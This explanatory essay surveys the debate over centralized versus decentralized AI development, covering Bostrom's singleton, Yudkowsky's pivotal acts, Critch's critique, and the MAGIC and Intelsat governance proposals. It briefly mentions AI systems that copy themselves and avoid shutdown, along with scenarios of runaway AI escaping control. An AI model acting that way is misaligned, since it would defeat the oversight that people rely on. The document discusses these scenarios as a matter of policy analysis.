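# Centralized or Decentralized AI Development: The Dispute Between Safety and Participatory Camps

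## What the two camps disagree about

Researchers, technologists and policy advocates disagree about how many people and organisations should build, use, make decisions about and be able to halt the most capable AI systems. Both sides describe what they want as safety. One side mostly fears that an advanced AI system will escape human control, and many of its proposals would leave the development of such systems, or the power to stop that development, to a few people or organisations. The other side mostly fears concentrating power in this way.

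### The camps

The "safety camp" is made up of people who worry most about catastrophe from advanced AI, above all the loss of human control over it. Many come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Among its best-known scientists are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on AI. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it too, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit in this camp, went much further in October 2025.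 In its Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, it called for a prohibition on AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

The "participatory camp" wants many people to build and govern technology, through digital democracy, plural institutions and open tools. One member is Audrey Tang, who became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016 and is now its ambassador at large for cyberspace governance. Doom Debates (2026), a debate programme, introduced her as co-author with Glen Weyl of *Plurality*, a book about technology for cooperation across diverse groups. The camp also includes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, whose d/acc programme promotes decentralized defensive technology, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public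 input into AI. Tang's essay *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, gives the camp's central demand in its subtitle, that citizens, not corporations, should decide what counts as "aligned" AI, meaning AI that behaves as people want it to.

The two camps overlap, and some people belong to both. Tang signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Hinton and Bengio. Tang later explained the signature, rating AI, pandemics and nuclear proliferation as similar risks and climate change as a greater one. The Future of Life Institute made public support a condition of lifting its proposed ban.

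The camps do not divide neatly over whether AI is dangerous, although outsiders often describe them that way. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by Asawa and Gonzalez, describes one camp that wants tight control of powerful models because bad actors could misuse them, and another that regards the safety warnings as fearmongering, sincere or not, that helps a few companies shut out competitors. The second description fits some advocates of open AI but not Tang, who accepts the warnings but disagrees with the proposed remedy.

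### Four questions about centralization

The word "centralization" covers four questions that both sides tend to conflate. The first is who builds frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The second is who has access to it, whether as a paying user or by downloading and modifying a system. The third is who decides what it may do, whose values it follows, and when a company may release it. The fourth is who can stop it, by blocking a release, cutting off access to chips, or withdrawing a system already in use.

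*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) draws similar distinctions within the opposite term. Some of the researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one at the Collective Intelligence Project and one at Google DeepMind, so the paper is a product of both camps. They found that people who talk of democratising AI may mean spreading its use, its development, its profits or its governance, and that these goals can conflict. For example, if the public prefers to restrict access to a dangerous system, making governance more democratic makes development less democratic. It is also possible to share the benefits of a system without sharing access to it. Because a drug-discovery tool can also be used to find toxins, a designated user might run it in a controlled setting while everyone who needs the resulting medicines gets them.

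Aviation is the clearest example of how the four answers can differ. Competing firms build planes, anyone with a ticket can fly on them, and a single agency, the US Federal Aviation Administration, certifies them and can ground them without building any itself. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the agency as an example in an essay on capability restraint, his term for deliberately slowing or stopping AI development to gain time for safety. He adds that having such an agency does not mean only one company may make planes.

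On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the Commerce Department had sent the order. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The department, which had built neither model, gave no specific account of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Its objection was about who decides and how, because this order came without a fair and transparent statutory process.

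The four answers still depend on one another. The order took effect within about a day because Anthropic had kept the weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, to itself. No government can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so that kind of wide access reduces everyone's power to stop a model's use.

Carlsmith thinks that stopping and building are also harder to separate between countries than within one. Within a country, a neutral agency can read a company's safety case and approve or refuse the next step without companies revealing their secrets to rivals. The United States and China have no third party that both would trust with their algorithms. Plans for international restraint therefore tend towards a single joint project, or towards one country strong enough to enforce the rules on the rest, which is Carlsmith's main worry about them.

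In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Tang warned of the opposite mistake. She said that people who receive a share of distributed computing power, but do not locally align the AI that runs on it, have given up "the sovereignty of alignment", which leaves someone else to decide how the AI behaves.

### What counts as a crux

A disputed claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their position on the larger question. The usual formulation comes from Duncan Sabien's *Double crux* (2017), an essay written for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR's example is a disagreement over school uniforms. One person favours them and believes that they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. That belief is a crux for her if learning that it was false would make her stop favouring uniforms. It is a double crux if her opponent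 also denies the belief and would favour uniforms on learning that it was true.

A claim is a crux if settling it the other way would change someone's position, and often it would not. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on cruxes, created by Pablo, uses the related term "true rejection" in describing how critics often raise an objection, get a full answer to it, and reject the view anyway. For example, someone who opposes a single AI project because it would be slow, but would oppose a fast one just as firmly, has not named a crux.

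Resolving a crux, a question whose answer would shift people's views, may still leave most of a disagreement in place. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spend eight weeks in 2023 forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants also searched for the questions, most of them resolving by 2030, whose answers would shift those forecasts most. The worried group finished at a median of 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would catch AI systems with dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, removing roughly a twentieth of the disagreement. The figure does not carry over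 to the safety and participatory camps, because the study's groups were divided over how large the danger is, but it is a reason to doubt that settling one fact would end a dispute like this.

### Five developers or one

A plausible crux between the camps is whether several AI developers could contain one that fails. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the answer.

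Suppose five developers build very powerful AI, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing badly, for example by losing control of its system. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the world is safe only if all five succeed. The chance of that is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the risk of catastrophe is about 41%, compared with 10% for a single developer. Under this assumption, each additional developer raises the risk.

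If the developers still in control can contain the failed systems as long as they are in the majority, a catastrophe requires at least three of the five to fail. There are ten ways for exactly three to fail, each with a probability of 0.1^3 × 0.9^2, or 0.081%, which gives 0.81%. Four or five failures add about 0.05%, for a total of about 0.9%. Having five developers instead of one therefore cuts the risk by a factor of more than ten under this assumption, whereas it roughly quadrupled the risk under the first.

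Having several developers reduces the risk only if each is fairly unlikely to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, five developers whose majority can contain the rest also carry a 50% risk, the same as one alone. If the chance is higher than 50%, five are riskier than one. Someone who expects almost any attempt to control superintelligence to fail will therefore not be reassured by having more developers, and will want nobody to build it.

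The model also leaves out at least three things, one of which is correlation. Real developers use similar methods and chips, and may make the same mistake. Suppose that half the time all five succeed or fail together, with a 10% chance of failing, and half the time they are independent. The risk when one failure is enough falls from 41% to about 25%, and the risk under majority containment rises from 0.9% to about 5%. Correlation moves both figures towards the single developer's 10%, so it weakens both camps' arguments.

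The model also leaves out racing. It keeps each developer's risk at 10% regardless of the number of rivals, but a developer with a competitor close behind has less time for safety work. In a toy example about two countries, Carlsmith puts the chance of extinction at 50% or 60% if one of them rushes to superintelligence and at 10% if neither does. If racing only doubled the risk per developer to 20% in the five-developer model, the overall risk would be 67% without containment and 6% with it. The risk with containment would still be lower than the 10% risk from a single developer who doesn't rush, and would stay lower until racing raised the risk per developer to about 25%.

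The omission that most concerns the participatory camp is abuse of power. A lone developer who keeps perfect control of superintelligence may use it to rule everyone else. If the chance of that is also 10% when control holds, the single developer's total risk rises from 10% to 19%. Many would put the chance of abuse far higher. In Asawa and Gonzalez's sketch, critics of the frontier companies regard consolidated power as the greatest existential risk. The right estimate depends on the other questions about centralization, such as whether an outside body can stop the developer.

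### How concentrated the frontier is now

The real number of developers is close to the number in the model. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) called the frontier a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The research group Epoch AI counted five leading developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), adding Meta and SpaceXAI. By its median estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

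Entering the AI industry is expensive and getting more so. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

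Who owns the chips is a separate question from who uses them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world total, though their share is growing. Plenty of capacity exists outside the frontier labs, but most of it belongs to the same few owners.

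Access to AI models is much less concentrated than their development, because some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to run and modify. In the 1 September 2026 ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in time by finding when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the companies may have had private models at those levels sooner, which would make the true gap longer.

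Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag on hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The cyber figure is probably the most relevant to the containment assumption, since anyone trying to contain a runaway system would need those skills more than a good general score. Half a year is a long time to be outmatched if capabilities are advancing fast, although the leading labs are much closer to one another and might still contain such a system.

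In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) argues that the structure of the AI market is still unsettled and describes four ways it could develop, depending on whether capital costs stay high and whether models become interchangeable. At one extreme, the cost of capable models falls sharply and many companies catch up, as makers of generic drugs do once a patent expires. At the other, each generation needs more chips, data and money than the last, and only the largest technology companies can keep competing.

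## Pivotal acts and the argument for one decisive actor

According to one long-standing view in the safety camp, having a few leading labs with open-weight followers some months behind is close to the worst possible arrangement, even though it may look like healthy competition. If a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone, each new developer adds another chance of disaster, as in the five-developer model without containment, and somebody has to be able to stop them all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known versions of this argument.

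### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that spread until everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. It might do very little from day to day and leave people to pursue their own aims, much as a liberal state does.

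All of these can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each party has a reason not to. Bostrom also mentions extreme inequality, since a state or small group with a decisive technological lead could take whatever it wanted, whereas an existing singleton might share the gains more fairly.

The drawbacks Bostrom listed for a singleton are ones the participatory camp might also raise. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better-run countries give reformers a model. If the whole world goes wrong at once, none of these correctives is available, and with good enough surveillance a bad singleton might last forever. Bostrom forecast that a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, but he warned that trying to create one by force could itself be dangerous.

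### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) later gave a reason for wanting something close to a singleton. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

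Bostrom classes nuclear weapons as a "grey" technology, one that is harmful but does not by default destroy civilization, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. The US government might have closed every physics department. Students would still have guessed at the reason, some correctly, and scientists abroad would have found the secret independently. Eventually people would have started destroying cities, some out of curiosity.

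Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. States also cannot reliably solve coordination problems with one another when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis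 is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

The danger can take several forms. A technology may let individuals cause mass destruction, as nuclear bombs would if they were easy to make. If one person in a million would use it, that is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. A technology may also give a few powerful actors an incentive to do enormous harm, for instance if only the side that strikes first in a nuclear crisis would survive. It may lead a great many people to do small harms that add up, as would happen if global warming were much more severe. Or everyone may be careful, agree to go ahead, and then discover that they had missed something fatal in their calculations.

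In a footnote, Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence among the cases of powerful actors with bad incentives. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone more reckless. A freely available model that could help an individual make a pandemic virus would belong with the easy bombs. So AI could plausibly be a black ball in two ways that call for different remedies.

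Bostrom reaches those remedies by ruling out alternatives. Ending technological progress altogether would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours holding back especially dangerous research and speeding up protective work. Making people less destructive would achieve little. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because the number of destructive people a given technology would require is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 5% of a range spanning six orders and 10% of a range spanning three. One actor's decision to be more careful also does little if less careful actors come later.

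That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual from committing a mass atrocity, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they would rather not. Neither can replace the other. A government that watches all its citizens is no less likely to start a war, and Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance might even make wars between states worse. For a race between American and Chinese labs, then, his argument supports an authority that can bind governments and companies, but it supports watching everybody only if individuals could cause a catastrophe on their own.

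The paper's best-known passage describes how everybody might be monitored. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the feed and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum discussion of the draft, one reader said the scenario was clearly an extreme hypothetical but warned that people would report it as a policy recommendation.

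Bostrom himself lists ways such powers could go wrong. They could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority crush unpopular beliefs, and if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Even building the system and leaving it switched off would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because of the risk that someone would later switch it on. He suggests a design that could operate only with the consent of several independent parties, but he doesn't reach an overall judgment on whether the world should move in this direction.

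Two other passages explain why the reservations don't settle the matter for people who fear concentrated power. Warning of a black ball might come only hours or days ahead, so the machinery would have to exist beforehand. And as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would suffice. Even someone who accepts that Bostrom was only exploring the idea can object that this part of the argument doesn't require the dominant power to be legitimate. Vitalik Buterin's criticism of centralized defence begins from a similar worry.

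### Why a careful first developer was not enough

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied similar reasoning to AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) supposes that the first developer is careful and wants to do no harm. He argues that because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, five other actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the leader could. An agreement among the big developers to hold back would only delay this, he argues, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

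Yudkowsky argues that if the leading developer builds only weak, harmless systems, this does not stop another lab, such as Facebook's, from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that while a careful developer still has the lead, it must carry out a "pivotal act", meaning something that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

He also argues that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act. If modest abilities were enough, people could already do it themselves. They can't, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who might try. An AI strong enough to stop them all is also strong enough to be deadly if its makers have got its goals wrong, so the careful developer has to solve the hardest part of alignment quickly and on the first attempt.

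His usual example of a pivotal act was disabling all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems train and run. He wrote that he did not advocate this. He used it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would require, and tested alignment proposals by asking whether they could control a system that strong. But he also wrote that every known pivotal act was outside the range of ideas that respectable people will discuss, and that he expected this to remain so. His disclaimer therefore applies only to disabling GPUs, not to the case for some act of that size.

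The essay also shows that he thought the situation was desperate enough to accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That follows if the alternative is near-certain extinction. Anyone who doubts that extinction is nearly certain has good reason to keep such a system away from people who think this way.

Yudkowsky's premise about followers has held up fairly well, since open-weight models closely trail the best public ones. The rising cost of staying at the frontier offers little protection if the danger comes from reaching a certain level of ability, whether or not a developer reaches it first. The premise that the leading developer must stop the followers itself is much easier to doubt.

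### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, disputed that premise in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022). He agreed that unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and that if other projects carry on after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably cause a disaster. But he denied that the first developer should therefore use its AGI to attack the others. He argued that well before AGI, a lab will probably have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the other labs.

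Critch also argued that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. Rivals who learn that a lab plans to disable their hardware will fear for their property and perhaps their own safety, and they will race harder to build powerful AI first. The lab has to hire people who are willing to break into other companies' systems, and its managers then have to wonder what else those people might do for the greater good. If the lab does build a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that AGI labs should shut down the others by force, though he said the leading labs did not advocate this.

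He thought humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as an AI loose on the internet, but he did not want AGI companies to be the ones planning to use them.

Later events partly support his view. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 took two models offline without any rival lab having to attack anything. MIRI itself now cites calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. However, the order is not evidence that anyone could stop a Chinese lab or an open-weight model.

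In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch described pivotal processes as an alternative to pivotal acts. Suppose the internet became far more secure and included a network of devices that could physically shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. The outcome might be the same, but the process would reach it piecemeal, and no lab would appear to be about to change the whole world by itself. He quoted Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act would be enough and drew the opposite lesson, that a single actor strong enough to succeed is too dangerous to encourage.

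Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the process sounded milder only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices and what violence those people would use against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He had chosen a frightening example to be frank about what any solution would involve. Another commenter, who works on hardware and software security, asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI in China. These are good questions, and Critch's sketch doesn't answer them. They show that a process with many participants can still coerce those outside it, but not that it would frighten rivals as much as one company's secret plan or be as easy for one person to abuse.

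Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argued that an action that causes little harm itself can still be unsafe if great harm follows because nobody did more. His example was the US drug regulator's early block on Covid-19 tests, which prevented harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the virus. He expected some AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless something decisive happened first, and thought extra actors and committees would slow the most careful project when it had the least time to spare. He wanted people to discuss both acts and processes without stigma.

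He estimated that if humanity is saved, there is about a 2 to 5% chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. One of his opponents in the thread gave planned pivotal acts about the same odds. The opponent attributed the gap between their views to different beliefs about whether AI abilities arrive in sudden jumps and how likely catastrophe is by default.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of the second belief. Suppose that a lab's intention to carry out a pivotal act ruins half of the futures that would otherwise go well, by causing racing and fear, and rescues one in twenty of those that would otherwise end in catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% should want the lab to keep its plan, since it raises the chance of survival from 5% to 7.25%. If they put it at 10%, they should strongly oppose the plan, because it lowers the chance of survival from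 90% to 45.5%. The plan breaks even at about a 91% chance of catastrophe. Bensinger disliked the comparison with a desperate gamble and thought of a pivotal act as the right key for a particular lock, but putting much hope in a pivotal act still requires a grim view of the alternatives.

### Naam's burden of proof

*Two AI Futures to Choose From*, an essay by the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), presents the same choice more starkly. In his "Singleton" future, safety depends on one extremely powerful AI, and on the first people to build it also being the most trustworthy. In his "Plural" future, almost everyone has powerful AI, and safety comes from resilience and from many systems checking one another. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the Plural future but prefers it because it avoids the concentration of power behind some of the worst catastrophes of the last century.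 He says those who think AI is too dangerous for that future must prove it with extremely strong evidence, not just hypotheticals.

Naam's argument about tyranny is well supported, and he is right that nobody has proved the opposing case. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, called its central thesis unproven and dependent on open questions such as how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The rogue AI incidents that MIRI cites are evidence that control can fail, so "hypothetical" is too dismissive a word for the whole worry, but they are not evidence that one runaway system could defeat everyone else.

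Naam's use of history is weaker. He observes that the printing press, the internet, mobile phones and most other technologies have improved life overall. Bostrom would agree, but would add that people can only look back on technologies that did not destroy them. A long run of beneficial technologies is some evidence that catastrophic ones are rare, but it is little evidence about whether an unusual new technology is one of them. The world also tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons instead of giving them to everybody, and partly because of treaties and other such efforts, only nine states have them. Rod Deyo, one of Naam's readers, made the point by asking him to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

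The burden of proof is also hard to place on one side, because a bad singleton might never fall and human extinction would be permanent. Naam's Plural future needs its own evidence that the many AIs could contain one that escapes control. He offers an analogy with plural societies, but their members are all human and of roughly similar ability. His demand for proof works better against someone who would give one company supreme power on the basis of an argument than against someone who wants nobody to build such powerful AI, an option missing from his two futures.

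### A halt for everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares now argue for that missing option. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book's main claim is that humans will lose control by default once anyone builds superhuman AI. MIRI (2026) makes the same claim about superhuman AI built by "anyone, anywhere" with present methods, and supports an international prohibition. Its governance team published a draft agreement for one in November 2025. MIRI had turned towards policy in 2023, when government action began to look more achievable. *AGI Ruin* had already said that only a worldwide stop to progress could lift the deadline, so the main change was in the judgment about whether governments might do it.

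The charge that the safety camp wants to rule is wrong about Yudkowsky and Soares's position. People who hoped to rule through superintelligence would want an exception for their own project, and they ask for none. The charge fits the 2022 argument better, since one developer would override every other on its own judgment, but even there the aim was to prevent a disaster, not to govern afterwards. Other parts of the camp still favour a single project, and the charge has to be judged separately for them.

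A halt that leaves nobody building superintelligence still needs somebody to detect violations and act against governments that refuse to comply. This is the global governance in Bostrom's argument. He compares a state that rejects vital safeguards, even out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. An agency that could overrule every such state, and that nobody could challenge, would be a singleton in his sense even if it enforced only one rule. Even someone who trusts the agency's founders could distrust the agency, because other people might end up controlling it. Bostrom has the same worry about the surveillance system on standby.

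## One joint project to build AGI

A worldwide ban on building superintelligence needs an enforcer, and some proposals would allow only that enforcer to build it. Others would merge the AI projects of one country or alliance so that it reaches AGI before its rivals. Both kinds of plan would put the most capable AI in a single organisation, though for nearly opposite reasons. Some of the most detailed criticism of these plans comes from within the safety camp.

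### A ban with one exception

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. A treaty would create it, perhaps with the United States and China in the lead, and any country could join. Members would forbid everyone else to train a model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would be unaffected.

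Enforcement would begin with cloud computing companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run and would have to refuse any above the limit. Later, the members would also track AI chips, and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

Researchers at MAGIC would first look for designs that matched the abilities of GPT-4, the leading system at the time, and that they could prove safe. They would extend those abilities slowly, and only after finding such a design. If they couldn't prove a design safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in isolated compartments, on computers cut off from the internet, under what the proposal calls "lifestyle monitoring". Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and nobody could work on similar AI after leaving. The proposal suggests somewhere like Singapore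 as the site, partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

Member countries would share MAGIC's results more than its research. MAGIC would first give every member scientific findings, perhaps a cure for a disease, after checking them for safety. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the economic gains. Scientists from most member countries would never see the models, because secrets are harder to keep when many countries have access. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have many countries join the ban but limit who takes part in the research.

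*Taking control*, another policy paper from 2023, also backs MAGIC. It promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI and would allow innovation once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe. Even an honest council of leaders and experts would not meet Audrey Tang's demand that citizens decide what AI should do.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede several weaknesses in their proposal. The FLOP limit works only while computing power remains a good guide to a model's ability, so it would have to be lowered as algorithms improved. One central laboratory may also be worse at safety research than many laboratories trying different ideas. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be somewhat less secure. They leave aside whether governments would agree to either arrangement.

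Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, as evidence that such bans can work. They admit, however, that there is little empirical evidence yet for safer kinds of advanced AI, whereas manufacturers had a safer substitute for the ozone-damaging chemicals. If nobody ever finds a safer kind of advanced AI, the ban becomes permanent and MAGIC does only research. Eliezer Yudkowsky might accept that outcome, but it isn't what the member countries would have agreed to.

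### CERN and the Manhattan Project

Plans for a "CERN for AI" are named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which governments fund jointly. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and the experimental fusion reactor ITER as precedents because each concentrates equipment that hardly anyone could duplicate. CERN is only a partial precedent for MAGIC, however. Cost rather than law keeps rivals from building another Large Hadron Collider, and CERN publishes its results, whereas people who leaked MAGIC's results could go to prison.

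A "CERN for AI" could mean a joint project with or without a ban on other developers. With a ban, it would be close to MAGIC. Without one, it would add a public laboratory to the private ones. In the five-developer model, it would be a sixth developer, which helps if the others can contain a failure and hurts if they can't.

The call for a "Manhattan Project" came from people who want to speed up AI development. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the first was for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Only one country would take part, and its government would control the programme.

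It is less clear that the commission wanted a single laboratory. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. If the government paid three competing labs, it would centralize the funding and perhaps the decisions, but the labs would still develop AGI separately.

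Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that hardly anyone in the West was spending money on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the government created the effort from almost nothing. An AI version would have to merge, close or hire companies that already spend enormous sums.

No government has adopted MAGIC or merged its AI companies into an AGI project. The closest U.S. effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and national laboratories to use AI in science, according to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website. By July 2026, agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 of its projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That averages about $18 million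 a project, which is too little to build a frontier model.

In October 2026 Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. The government states on the same website that America is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win it. It has therefore adopted the commission's aim, while competing companies still build the technology.

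### Intelsat with a kill switch

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill. The paper bases its design for a joint AGI project on a less famous precedent, Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and expected AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

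In 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% from its partners, so it needed the support of at least some Europeans. For a few of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely. The network covered every continent by 1969.

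The partners had accepted American control on the promise that the terms would be renegotiated later, and they were. From 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and the American company that had managed the system began to lose that role.

Hadshar and MacAskill left open whether anyone should build AGI jointly. Forethought's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours a joint project and includes a draft treaty. The treaty's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join as an ordinary member. The note calls this list unrepresentative and unjust to most of the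 world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country deciding alone.

The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise. Members would need the project's permission to exceed 10^27 FLOP themselves, a threshold a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. "Intelsat for AGI" would begin by accelerating, to gain a large enough lead to slow down or pause later, whereas MAGIC would start slowly and speed up only with proof of safety.

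Countries outside the project that refrained from frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to its models, a share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that continued frontier training would lose all trade in AI.

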